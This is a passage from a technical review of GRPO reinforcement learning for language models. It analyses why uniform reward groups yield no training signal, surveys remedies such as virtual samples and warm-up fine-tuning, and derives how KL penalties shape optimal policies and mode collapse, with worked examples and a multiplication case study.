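where ∇p is the change in the weights that raises p fastest. The proof rests on the fact that lowering the total probability of the wrong answers must raise that of the right ones. Pass@G is 1 − (1 − p)^G, and its gradient is G times the expression above, so the average update also raises the chance that at least one answer in a group passes.

The theorem describes an average, and a single update can do the opposite. Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a prompt: the right answer with a probability of 1%, a common wrong answer with 90% and a rare wrong answer with 9%. It stores a score for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, as a language model does for tokens.

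Penalising the common wrong answer once raises the right answer's log-probability by 0.092 times the learning rate, whereas penalising the rare wrong answer once lowers it by 0.718 times the learning rate. It falls because penalising the rare wrong answer raises the scores of the other two answers in proportion to their current probabilities. The common wrong answer's score rises 90 times as much as the right answer's, so its probability rises and the probabilities of both other answers fall.

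Among failures, the common answer turns up ten times as often as the rare one, so the average effect is

(10/11) × 0.092 − (1/11) × 0.718 ≈ +0.018.

This is positive, as the theorem requires, but about one-fortieth the size of the harmful effect. A trainer has to average over many failures before the benefit outweighs the noise.

The balance gets worse as p falls. The gradient ∇p equals p times the average gradient of the passing answers' log-probability, so it shrinks along with p, while every failure still scores −1. At p = 0 the penalties cancel on average and leave only random movement. In a neural network, answers also share weights, so penalising a wrong answer can lower the probability of a right answer that starts with the same steps. The theorem also leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

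The theorem does not explain why the two rules differed so much on GSM8K. Averaged over all groups, the Sign rule's update for a prompt is 2∇p. With groups of four, the average group-mean update is between 1.4 and 1.5 times ∇p at every success rate, because the mixed groups are rarer but have larger advantages. GRPO's average update is therefore less than a third smaller than the Sign rule's.

Nie and colleagues conclude that the share of groups with any signal matters more than the average size of the update. They also tested an intermediate rule that gives each answer in an all-fail group of four a score of −1/4. Its average update is smaller than the group mean's, but it reached 45.9%. This result fits their conclusion but doesn't show why frequent, noisy updates should work better than occasional strong ones.

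Results on other models and problems are mixed. The Sign rule raised Qwen3-8B from 57.5% to 75.1% and Llama-3.1-8B from 70.4% to 81.7%, but each result comes from only two or three runs, with no group-mean runs for comparison. The rule did not improve Qwen3.5-2B, which stayed at 17.4%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to success probabilities near zero on most prompts. That may be right, but the 9-billion-parameter model started at only 25.5% and gained 48 points, so starting accuracy is a poor guide to whether the rule will work.

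They also tested the models trained with groups of eight on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. Three group-mean runs scored 32.0%, 32.0% and 32.8%. Three Sign runs scored 43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2%, with a lower average of 29.3%.

### How the rate varies with model size

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Advantage Collapse Rate, a training statistic that tracks the share of uniform groups. It is the fraction of groups in each batch whose rewards have a standard deviation below a tiny threshold, typically one millionth. GRPO already computes these standard deviations, so recording the rate takes almost no extra computation.

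They trained six models on 500 mathematics problems of intermediate difficulty, using groups of eight sampled answers per problem. The table gives the rate and the accuracy on MATH-500 for five of the models, trained with ordinary GRPO and with a remedy described below.

| Model | Collapse rate, GRPO | Collapse rate, remedy | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.45 | 0.18 | 24.6% | 31.4% |
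| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.14 | 36.8% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.28 | 0.11 | 72.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.40 | 0.15 | 58.6% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.33 | 0.14 | 65.0% | 74.1% |

Uniform groups were more common with smaller models, but even the 14-billion-parameter model got no training signal from more than a quarter of its groups. All these runs used β = 0, so a KL penalty did not cause the missing signal.

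A high rate of uniform groups early in training is associated with lower final accuracy. Across 245 combinations of model size, problem difficulty and group size, the average rate over the first 100 steps had a correlation of −0.785 with final accuracy on MATH-500. This correlation is useful for spotting bad configurations early. It is weaker evidence that uniform groups cause poor results, because larger models have fewer of them and would score higher anyway.

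Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, report an even stronger correlation, −0.86, between the share of problems on which every answer fails and relative test performance. They compared two versions of GRPO at a series of checkpoints and divided each version's score by the better score at that checkpoint, to remove the general rise in scores during training. But successive checkpoints of the same two runs are not independent, so the correlation is in effect a detailed comparison of two runs. In their GRPO runs at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, more than 35% of problems gave no signal.

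### Repairing uniform groups

When every answer in a group gets the same reward, the remedy of He and colleagues is to add invented rewards before computing the group's average and standard deviation. These "virtual samples" have no text, so the policy cannot learn from them directly. If all eight answers fail and the trainer adds one virtual reward of 0.1, the average becomes 0.011 and each real answer gets an advantage of about −0.35. If all eight pass, a virtual reward of 0.5 gives each answer an advantage of about +0.35. The trainer adds more virtual rewards when the collapse rate is higher.

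Virtual samples apply the Sign rule's idea with a smaller, adjustable score. When He and colleagues used them only in all-fail groups, the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 58.6% to 63.2%. Using them only in all-pass groups gave 60.8%, and using them in both gave 67.2%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, virtual samples reached 74.1%, while dynamic sampling, which discards uniform groups and draws replacements, reached 68.3% and used 1.8 times as much compute for rollouts.

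On GSM8K, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 89.2% before training, 71.8% after GRPO and 77.4% after training with virtual samples. Even with virtual samples, five of the six models ended below their untrained accuracy. Uniform groups might slow improvement, but a loss this large must have some other cause, and restoring the training signal reversed only part of it.

Zhang and colleagues first try to find a real success by sampling eight answers to each problem and, if all fail, two more at a time until one passes or the batch's budget runs out. This raised the share of problems with at least one pass by 26%. For groups whose answers still all pass or all fail, they replace the observed success rate with (c + 1)/(n + 2), where c is the number of passes among n answers. A group of eight failures then has a baseline of 0.1 instead of 0, so each failure gets a negative advantage. They also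 discard surplus failures from mixed groups. Together these changes cut training computation for the 1.5-billion-parameter model by 48%, with accuracy equal to or slightly above GRPO's.

A larger fixed group is simpler, but it does not always improve accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues compared groups of 4 and 16 on grade-school mathematics at three model sizes, with two seeds each. Only the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, clearly benefited from the larger groups. Its pass@1 on MATH-500 was 70.8% before training, 73.2% with groups of 4 and 75.7% with groups of 16. On GSM-Plus, a set of modified grade-school problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.3% with groups of 4 and 30.8% with groups of 16.

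This does not show that smaller models in general need larger groups, because the 1.5-billion-parameter model was the one already fine-tuned for reasoning. Ghosh and colleagues also added rewards to reduce sparsity, and rewards within groups kept varying throughout training, so there were fewer groups with identical rewards for a larger group size to fix.

### When one answer in 256 is valid

In *ANCORA*, Yang (2026) describes how rare successes might break a policy as well as slow its progress. Yang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, to write programs for Verus, a tool that checks proofs that a program meets its specification. Before this training, the model passed on 0.4% of its attempts at the main benchmark, or about one in 256. At that rate, only 3% of groups of eight attempts would contain a valid program.

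Updates from those few groups give too much weight to the failures that were sampled and none to the rest. If there are 256 equally likely outputs and only one is valid, an update based on all of them pushes strongly towards the valid output and slightly away from each of the 255 invalid ones, with a weight of 1/256. A group of eight with one success pushes towards the valid output about as strongly, but gives each of its seven failures a weight of 1/8, which is 32 times as much. The other 248 invalid outputs get no push. Yang argues that the policy learns to avoid these particular failures, and that correct outputs resembling them can become less likely too.

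The optimiser can then carry the update further. Yang used AdamW, which moves the weights using momentum, a running average of past gradients. With the usual setting, each step retains 90% of the previous average. If the following batches contain only uniform groups, the leftover momentum keeps moving the weights for roughly ten more steps, while weight decay shrinks them slightly. According to Yang, this drift makes valid outputs rarer, which leads to longer stretches without signal and more drift.

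Yang calls this a plausible mechanism rather than a proof, and there are reasons to doubt how much of the effect comes from momentum. AdamW always applies most of a gradient in later steps, so the leftover movement is largely a delayed part of the last useful update. Also, a step has no reward gradient only if rewards are uniform within every group in its batch. Yang's batches held up to 64 groups of attempted programs. If one output in 256 is valid, only about 13% of batches of that size would contain no success. With four groups per batch, the figure would be 88%, so the effect should matter more in small batches.

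The breakdowns Yang describes in most detail are not direct tests of the account. The model also wrote new specifications for itself to solve, and in one run the share that were valid fell from 71% between steps 200 and 300 to 2% by step 580, though success was not rare when the decline began. In a matched run, changing how the trainer chose earlier specifications as starting points kept validity high, but the entropy of the specifications fell from 1.13 to 0.046. Yang suggests that preventing this narrowing would need an explicit entropy or KL term, but did not test one.

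Raising p before the main training worked. Yang fine-tuned the model on 68 demonstrations, then repeatedly on programs and specifications that the model had written and Verus had accepted. The model's success rate rose from 0.4% to 26.6%. If every task had that success rate, only 8% of groups of eight would be uniform.

Reinforcement learning then raised the model's score to 81.5%, but the model trained on the benchmark's own specifications, so this score does not measure performance on unseen problems. In a separate run that trained on specifications from a different benchmark, accuracy on a Verus version of MBPP rose from 8.8% to 36.2%. Each result comes from a single run.

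### The same limit before GRPO

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, had already proved that a low spread of rewards leaves little to learn from, whether or not the trainer compares answers in groups. For a single prompt, the size of the gradient of the expected reward is at most

6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3).

Here L is the length of the answer in tokens, γ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's possible answers. For a reward of 1 or 0, σ is √(p(1 − p)). The factor σ^(2/3) is 0.63 when p = 0.5 and 0.046 when p = 0.0001. The bound applies even when the average reward is far from its maximum. Razin and colleagues prove a similar bound for PPO.

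The bound applies to the exact average gradient, so it still holds with larger groups. It also holds for the Sign rule, whose average update is the gradient of a reward of +1 or −1. Larger groups and the Sign rule can both make better use of a weak signal, but they cannot make the signal strong for a prompt that the model almost always fails.

In experiments with two older models, GPT-2 and T5-base, Razin and colleagues found that three of seven text-generation datasets contained many prompts whose rewards were low and hardly varied. Reinforcement learning barely improved the rewards on those prompts. Higher learning rates, different temperatures and an entropy bonus did not solve the problem, but a short period of supervised training helped. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised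 training on all of them. Yang's warm-up is a later example of the same remedy.

### Missing signal or broken software

A flat reward curve can also come from a fault in the training code. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, found such a fault while training models of 70 to 410 million parameters with PPO and a learned reward. Some versions of the standard software marked the LoRA weights as not trainable when the PPO stage began, without warning. The policy still generated answers and the program still computed a loss, but no update changed the policy.

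To fix this, Haque and colleagues merged the LoRA weights from the earlier supervised training into the main model and attached a new, trainable set that started at zero. The merged model also served as the reference policy. They also found a numerical fault. In models below 200 million parameters, the low-precision number format bfloat16 could push the probability ratios used for clipping above a million during the first training steps. Switching to 32-bit numbers solved the problem.

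Frozen weights and a missing reward signal both produce a flat reward and a flat KL divergence, but the rewards within each group help to tell them apart. If a batch contains mixed groups, whose answers received different rewards, and their advantages are non-zero, but the LoRA weights are identical before and after the update, the software is at fault. If every group is uniform and β is 0, GRPO should leave the policy unchanged, so the test needs a mixed group. Temporarily rewarding the longer half of the answers in each group can create one. Momentum, weight decay and a KL penalty can all move the weights without a reward signal, so a change in the weights does not prove that there is one.

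Some training code automatically checks for missing signal. The GRPO set-up in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability in GRPO-based LLM Unlearning* (2026) stops a run if, on average, no more than 5% of groups carry a signal during the first pass through the data. That check would not detect frozen weights, because a frozen policy that passes half the time still produces many mixed groups.

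## What a binary reward and a KL penalty ask for together: a worked example with five answers

Once a policy samples some correct answers, the reward can start to change it. For pass-or-fail rewards with a KL penalty, a short formula gives the best-scoring policy. That policy makes fewer mistakes than the starting model but keeps the relative probabilities of the correct answers the same. Trained models often produce a much narrower range of answers, and researchers disagree about how much the objective contributes to this.

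### The best policy for five answers

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) uses an example with five possible answers. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other two earn 0, so the model starts with a success probability of 0.5.

The reward alone does not single out a best policy. A policy that always gives answer 1 has an average reward of 1, and so does any mixture of the three correct answers. The KL penalty breaks the tie. With the penalty, the trainer maximises

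J(π) = average reward − β · KL(π ‖ πref).

The table compares three policies that always pass.

| Policy | Average reward | KL from the start | J at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 1 | 1 | 2.303 | 0.770 |
| Three correct answers, equally likely | 1 | 0.745 | 0.925 |
| Three correct answers at 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.931 |

Dymetman calls the last of these the filtered model. It is the starting model with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to add up to one. Of all the policies that always pass, it has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

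The best policy of all is very close to the filtered model but keeps a trace of the wrong answers. Its formula is

π\*(y) = πref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging the objective shows why this policy is the best:

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so J is highest at π\*.

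With a pass-or-fail reward, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales all five.

| β | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Each wrong answer | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.100 | 0.220 | 0.180 | 0.250 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 0.134 | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.176 | 0.388 | 0.317 | 0.060 | 88.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.199 | 0.437 | 0.358 | 0.003 | 99.3% |
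| Approaching 0 | 0.200 | 0.440 | 0.360 | 0 | 100% |

Answer 2 is 2.2 times as likely as answer 1 in every row. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the filtered model. When β is exactly zero, all policies that always pass are again equally good, including one that always gives answer 1.

### When the penalty limits success

Let A be the success probability of the starting model. The correct answers together have a weight of A · e^(1/β) before rescaling, and the wrong ones have a weight of 1 − A. The best policy therefore succeeds with probability

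p = A · e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A · e^(1/β)).

Training can multiply the odds of success by e^(1/β). If A is one in a million and β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, but the best policy still passes only about 2% of the time. With β = 0.04, it passes more than 99.99% of the time.

The KL penalty for always passing explains the jump. The filtered model's divergence from the starting model is −ln A, or about 13.8 when A is one in a million. The penalty would be 1.38 at β = 0.1, which exceeds the reward of 1, but only 0.55 at β = 0.04.

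The same β therefore sets a different limit on each prompt. Dymetman calculates that a 90% success rate corresponds to β = 0.23 if the model starts at 10%, and to β = 0.45 if it starts at 50%. Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate, estimating the starting model's success rate, A, from samples, and calculating β from both.

At the small values of β common in reasoning runs, the penalty barely limits how much the odds of a correct answer can grow. The star-graph runs used β = 0.001, which allows the odds to grow by a factor of about 10^434, yet the model never sampled a correct path. The formula gives the best policy, but whether training can move towards it depends on which answers the model samples.

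### How GRPO changes the effective penalty

The limit depends on the gap between the rewards for a pass and a failure. With rewards of +1 and −1 the gap is 2, which has the same effect as halving β. GRPO changes the gap again by dividing the rewards by their standard deviation.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses this normalisation using the policy's exact success probability p. The standard deviation is σ = √(p(1 − p)), so the gap between the advantages of a pass and a failure is 1/σ. This has the same effect as leaving the rewards unnormalised and reducing the penalty coefficient from β to β · σ. Since σ is at most 0.5, normalisation at least halves the effective penalty. In the one-in-a-million example with β = 0.1, the best policy would then pass at least 99.8% of the time instead of 2%.

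Uniform groups, in which every answer gets the same reward, weaken this effect. With groups of four, GRPO's average update is 1.4 to 1.5 times ∇p, so the effective penalty is about 0.7β at every success rate. The limit in the example would then be about 55%.

The strength of the KL penalty can also depend on how the trainer averages over answer length. GRPO's original formula divides both the reward term and the KL term by the number of tokens, which keeps their balance within each answer but gives short answers more weight. If a trainer averages the KL over tokens but counts the reward once for the whole answer, the penalty becomes much weaker. For a 200-token answer, β = 0.1 would then act like β = 0.0005.

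The way GRPO estimates the KL divergence causes another difference. The estimate q − ln q − 1 has the correct average, but a trainer that differentiates it directly gets, on average, the gradient of KL(πref ‖ π), with the reference first. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that GRPO may have used this "forward" divergence by accident. They show that the best policy is then

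π(y) = β · πref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. With unnormalised rewards, β = 0.1 and A at one in a million, this policy passes about 90% of the time, compared with 2% under the usual "reverse" penalty. The calculation is exact for one-token answers and only a guide for longer ones, because GRPO applies the estimate token by token. Both penalties keep the correct answers in their original proportions.

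Two runs with the same β can therefore have very different effective penalties. Comparing them also requires knowing the reward scale, the group size and how the trainer computes the KL term.

### How success changes from round to round

Mroueh also follows a prompt's success rate through repeated rounds of GRPO. In each round, the policy becomes the best one for the advantages that the previous policy's success rate produces, while the reference stays fixed. If pₙ is the success rate after round n, then

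pₙ₊₁ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − A) / A) · exp(−1 / (β√(pₙ(1 − pₙ) + ε)))),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is the earlier success formula with β multiplied by the current standard deviation.

With A = 20% and β = 1, the rate rises to 75% after one round, falls to 72% and then 70%, and settles near 68%. The rate overshoots because σ is only 0.4 at the start and grows as p approaches one half, which strengthens the penalty. A prompt that starts at zero stays at zero, but Mroueh proves that if the starting rate is strictly between zero and one, any rate at which the process settles is higher than the starting rate.

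Mroueh reports that the process fails to converge with A = 0.1% and β = 5, a much larger β than the runs described so far have used. Starting from 0.1%, the formula gives 35%, then 0.15%, then 14%.

The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, that each round finds the exact optimum, and that no clipping is used. Mroueh shows that the success rate stays close to the prediction if the total error remains small. In a test with the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on grade-school mathematics, with β = 0.1, the average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5% in one pass through the data. The success rate rose quickly to 100% on some prompts, oscillated on others, and barely moved on those that started at zero.

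At β = 0.1, the theory predicts a final success rate close to 100% for any prompt that starts at 2% or higher. The KL penalty is therefore unlikely to have held the average at 37.5%. Imperfect optimisation and prompts that started near zero are better explanations.

Mroueh's idealised policy also keeps the correct answers in their original proportions in every round. It can explain why accuracy rises, but not why a model would stop producing some of its correct answers.

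### Why a model may settle on fewer answers

One possible reason is that the model being trained cannot represent the filtered model. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for the five-answer prompt. The broad one keeps the correct answers in their original proportions and passes 93% of the time. The narrow one passes 98% of the time but gives answer 3 in 88% of cases.

At β = 0.1 the broad policy scores 0.886 and the narrow one 0.858. At β = 0.04 the narrow policy scores higher, with 0.931 against 0.912. The two scores are equal at a β of about 0.064. If a model could reach only these two policies, the narrow one would be the better choice below that value, even though the filtered model would score higher than both.

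Dymetman argues that a similar choice often arises with language models. A model can repeat one correct answer just by making the right token likely at each position. To match the filtered model, it has to balance its probabilities wherever correct answers diverge, taking into account which continuations will eventually pass.

In a small experiment, the policy generates three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and passes if the first and last match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, and the starting model passes about 35% of the time. The policy being trained conditions only on the previous token, so its choice of the third token cannot depend directly on the first. Dymetman computed every probability and gradient exactly, so sampling noise did not cause the results.

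| β | Most likely sequences after training | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 at 37%, with the rest spread over many sequences | 2.52 |
| 0.2 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 000 at 97% | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 000 at 99.6% | 0.04 |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 and gives roughly 49% of its probability to the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.2, the policy gives those six almost no probability. Copying the previous token is an easy way to pass, but it can produce only 000, 111 and 222.

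The policy's limited memory does not explain the final step from three sequences to one. A policy that varies the first token and then copies it twice would also pass every time, and it could stay closer to the starting model than one that always writes 000, so it would score higher at every positive β. Gradient ascent must therefore have stopped short of the best policy available.

Dymetman's other results support this explanation. A policy that conditioned on both previous tokens, and so could represent the filtered model, also collapsed when β was small. Starting from a solution trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. This suggests lowering β gradually, although a result on 27 sequences may not hold for a full language model.

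### What happens without a KL penalty

Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective favours a broad policy over a narrow one. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) analyse a simple model with several correct answers and one wrong one, each with its own adjustable softmax score. They prove that, with a small enough learning rate, GRPO eventually puts all its probability on one correct answer. So does REINFORCE, an older method that uses the reward without comparing answers in a group.

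Training raises the scores of common answers more often, which makes them more common still. In the five-answer example, an average update raises answer 2's score 2.2 times as much as answer 1's, so the ratio of answer 2's probability to answer 1's grows. An answer that happens to appear more often early in training gains the same kind of advantage.

The theorem applies to training that continues forever, and it doesn't give a rate of convergence. GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and these become rarer as the wrong answer disappears, so a real run could end long before the policy collapses to a single answer. The theorem also assumes that each answer has its own score, whereas a language model uses the same weights for all its answers.

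Dang and colleagues prove that if training with REINFORCE and a KL penalty converges, the correct answers keep their original proportions, which matches the formula for the best policy. They do not prove that training converges, or that the same is true of GRPO.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the expected reward itself and treats the KL penalty as a way to counteract it that needs careful tuning. Its remedy divides each answer's reward by that answer's current probability, so that rare correct answers receive larger rewards. A KL penalty can then keep the policy near the reference without also having to prevent collapse.

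### Is the objective itself too narrow?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that KL-regularised training narrows the range of a model's answers by design. Under the best policy, the ratio between any two answers' probabilities is their ratio in the reference model multiplied by e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference between their rewards. Two correct answers with equal rewards therefore keep their original ratio at every β. If the reference model writes one 99 times as often as the other, so does the best policy.

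When correct answers earn slightly different rewards, a small β turns that difference into a large gap in probability. With β = 0.001, a bonus of 0.1 makes a correct answer more than 10^43 times as likely as one without the bonus that was equally likely under the reference policy. Anyone who adds a small formatting bonus to a pass-or-fail reward may therefore be specifying a much narrower policy than they intend.

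With a purely binary reward, the best policy removes wrong answers and keeps the starting model's balance among the correct ones. "Designed to mode collapse" is therefore too strong if the standard is the starting model's own variety, as it is for Dymetman. GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which every good answer should have a high probability, and the best policy can fail to meet it.

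One experiment tested the argument by training Qwen2.5-3B to choose randomly between 1 and 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single number. Most chose 1, which the starting model already favoured. The best policy would never favour 2, so any run that settled on 2 must have drifted there during training. The experiment therefore shows a failure of optimisation as well as the inherited bias.

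Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), gives rarer correct answers a larger reward. It takes the correct answer in the batch that is most likely under the reference as an anchor, z, and gives each correct answer y a reward of

r(z) + β · (ln πref(z) − ln πref(y)).

In the five-answer example with β = 0.1, answer 2 is the anchor and its reward stays at 1. The reward rises to 1.079 for answer 1 and to 1.020 for answer 3. These small additions make the three correct answers equally likely under the best policy.

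With MARA, many runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 almost equally often and still used the right format. The method suits tasks where every passing answer is equally good. In mathematics, a checker that tests only the final number also passes solutions with faulty reasoning. If the starting model rarely produces such solutions, MARA gives them extra reward.

### Training towards the filtered model

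Another approach is to make the filtered model the explicit target and change how training measures the policy's distance from it. As with the starting model, this distance can be reverse KL, with the policy first, or forward KL, with the target first.

In the five-answer example, a policy might drop answer 1 and give the other two correct answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. Its reverse KL from the filtered model is 0.22, but its forward KL is infinite because the filtered model sometimes gives answer 1. Another policy might keep all three correct answers in the same proportions as the filtered model but give wrong answers 10% of the time. Its forward KL is 0.11, but its reverse KL is infinite because the filtered model never gives a wrong answer.

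A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so its reverse KL from the filtered model, which gives failing answers none, is always infinite. Forward KL is usable, but a policy that minimises it can still fail often. In Dymetman's three-token experiment, the policy with the lowest forward KL kept much more variety but passed only 39% of the time, barely more than the starting model.

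Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use a family of measures between these extremes, with a setting α that runs from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and tested it on 200 problems that were not in its training data. Dymetman is a co-author, so the paper is not independent support for Dymetman's argument.

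With α = 0.25, the model had the highest pass@256 of the methods tested, and its pass@1 was well above the starting model's. With α at 0.995 or higher, its pass@1 matched that of the ordinary reinforcement learning methods, and its pass@256 was usually higher. No setting was best at both pass@1 and pass@256. GRPO without a KL penalty had a much higher pass@1 than the starting model, but the starting model scored higher by pass@16.

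GRPO with a strong ordinary KL penalty (β = 0.1) also helped, raising pass@1 while leaving pass@256 almost unchanged. The α = 0.25 model did better on both measures, but the evidence comes from one starting model and one kind of task. The method is also unstable at low values of α unless the trainer caps the largest rewards.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about reverse KL. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has overlooked the choice of divergence as a way to preserve variety. According to Dymetman, they improved both pass@1 and pass@k with forward KL and with a more symmetric measure. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also proposes approximating forward KL, using a target distribution built from each group of sampled answers.

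GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of target matters more than the direction of the KL, because a sufficiently flexible policy can match a target with several good answers under either direction. Dymetman's experiment with limited memory shows why the direction can still matter when the policy cannot reach its target.

### When falling entropy does harm

Some loss of entropy comes simply from removing errors. In the five-answer example, entropy falls from 1.57 in the starting model to 1.05 in the filtered model, and no correct answer becomes less likely. Even a policy that always gives answer 2 has zero entropy and passes every time on this prompt.

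The harm appears on problems where the favoured answer is wrong. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, so its pass@4 is 94%. If it narrows until it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@1 is still 50%, but its pass@4 falls to 50% because every attempt at a problem repeats the same answer.

Dang and colleagues observed this kind of split in Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, during supervised training on grade-school mathematics. Its average error fell, but more problems moved towards being solved every time or never. The model also came to use mostly one line of reasoning on each problem. This happened before any reinforcement learning, so a policy may already be narrow when the KL penalty begins to hold it near its starting point.

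To restore variety, they averaged the weights of an early and a late checkpoint from supervised training. The averaged model had a higher pass@k than the late checkpoint, and GRPO then improved its pass@1 with less data than it used from either checkpoint alone. If the starting model is narrow, restoring variety this way may be more useful than a stronger KL penalty, which would keep it narrow.

In the Lean experiments, narrowing helped on some problems and hurt on others. After GRPO training without a KL penalty, the model found many medium-difficulty problems easy, but it could no longer solve some hard problems within 256 attempts. With β = 0.1, fewer problems became easier, and only three became unsolvable. Across the α settings, models that drew on a wider range of earlier theorems tended to have a higher pass@256 and a lower pass@1.

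These results suggest that a KL penalty protects variety, but *SAGE* (2026) reviews several methods that weaken or replace the penalty and finds that they can raise pass@k, though often with unstable training or a lower pass@1. The findings may differ because the penalty preserves correct answers the starting model already gives, but also makes it harder to learn answers that model rarely gives.

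Comparing pass@1 with pass@k is most useful on unseen problems grouped by difficulty. If pass@k stays steady on the hard problems as entropy falls, the answers the model has stopped producing were probably mostly wrong. If pass@k falls on those problems while pass@1 rises overall, the model is losing solutions that repeated sampling could previously find.

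## The KL penalty when the reward gives no signal: a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning multiplication

When every answer in a group gets the same reward, the KL penalty is the only part of the objective that can change the policy, and it moves the policy back towards the reference. Tattersall attributes an unstable run, in which a small model learned multiplication, to this pull-back. Switching the penalty off for these groups raised accuracy on the hardest problems from 24% to 60%. The derivation is sound, but the evidence that the pull-back caused the instability is weak, because each version was run only once and Tattersall reports no KL curve.

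### The baseline run

Tattersall trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 24 hours on one A100 GPU. The training prompts asked for the product of two numbers, each with two to five digits, which makes 16 problem types. The baseline run sampled these types evenly. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers of up to 1,024 tokens. The trainer combined the gradients from 32 prompts into each update and used β = 0.01.

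The tests used 100 problems from each of five types, one of which, six digits by three, never appeared in training. Before training, the model solved none of the problems with two five-digit numbers. Of its answers to these, 34% were malformed and the other 66% were well formed but wrong, so formatting was not the main obstacle.

More than halfway through the baseline run, accuracy on the four-digit, five-digit and six-by-three problems fell to 0%, then recovered. The run ended with 72% accuracy on four-digit problems and 24% on five-digit ones. Of the 11,840 prompts in the run, 6,952 (58.7%) gave uniform groups.

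### How the penalty pulls the policy back

For one prompt, the trainer minimises

L = L_reward + β · KL(π ‖ πref).

If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero. L_reward is then zero whatever the weights are, so its gradient is zero too, as a lemma in *ExTra* (2026) confirms. What remains is

∇L = β · ∇KL(π ‖ πref).

The divergence is smallest when the policy equals the reference, so a small enough step down this gradient brings the two closer. This happens whether the answers all passed or all failed.

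A real update averages over a batch. With 58.7% of groups uniform, about 13 prompts in an average batch of 32 contribute a reward gradient, while all 32 contribute a KL gradient. Two-digit and five-digit problems depend on the same weights, so the KL gradient from a five-digit problem that the policy has never solved can undo some of what it has learned from two-digit problems.

The KL penalty is strongest relative to the reward on hard prompts, because the average reward gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to the success probability p and the KL gradient does not. If p falls from 10% to 1%, the penalty's relative strength increases about tenfold.

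Tattersall's remedy is to set β to zero on uniform groups and keep it at 0.01 on the others. When p is small, a fraction of about 8p of the groups of eight are mixed, so the penalty shrinks along with the reward gradient. The rule also changes the training objective, because the penalty nearly disappears on prompts that the policy almost always passes or fails, whereas the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty assumes that the penalty applies to every answer.

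### Why an all-fail start does not move

At the first step of training, the policy and the reference are the same model, as Ghosh and colleagues specify in their definition of GRPO training. The gradient of the KL divergence is therefore zero at that step, as in the star-graph runs.

The same is true of GRPO's estimate of the divergence, q − ln q − 1, where q = πref / π. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) derives its gradient for a single token, which simplifies to

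(1 − q) · ∇ log π.

At the start, q is exactly 1 for every token, so the KL penalty's gradient is zero for each sampled token, not just on average. If every answer also fails, neither the reward nor the penalty can change the policy, and an optimiser without weight decay, such as the one Tattersall used, leaves the weights unchanged.

The multiplication model avoided this because it could already solve most two-digit problems. Its first mixed groups moved it away from the reference, and every later uniform group pulled it back. The pull grows with distance from the reference. In the earlier example with two answers, where the reference gives each a probability of 0.5, the estimate's average gradient with respect to the first answer's score is the policy's probability for that answer minus 0.5. The gradient is 0.1 when that probability is 0.6 and 0.4 when it is 0.9.

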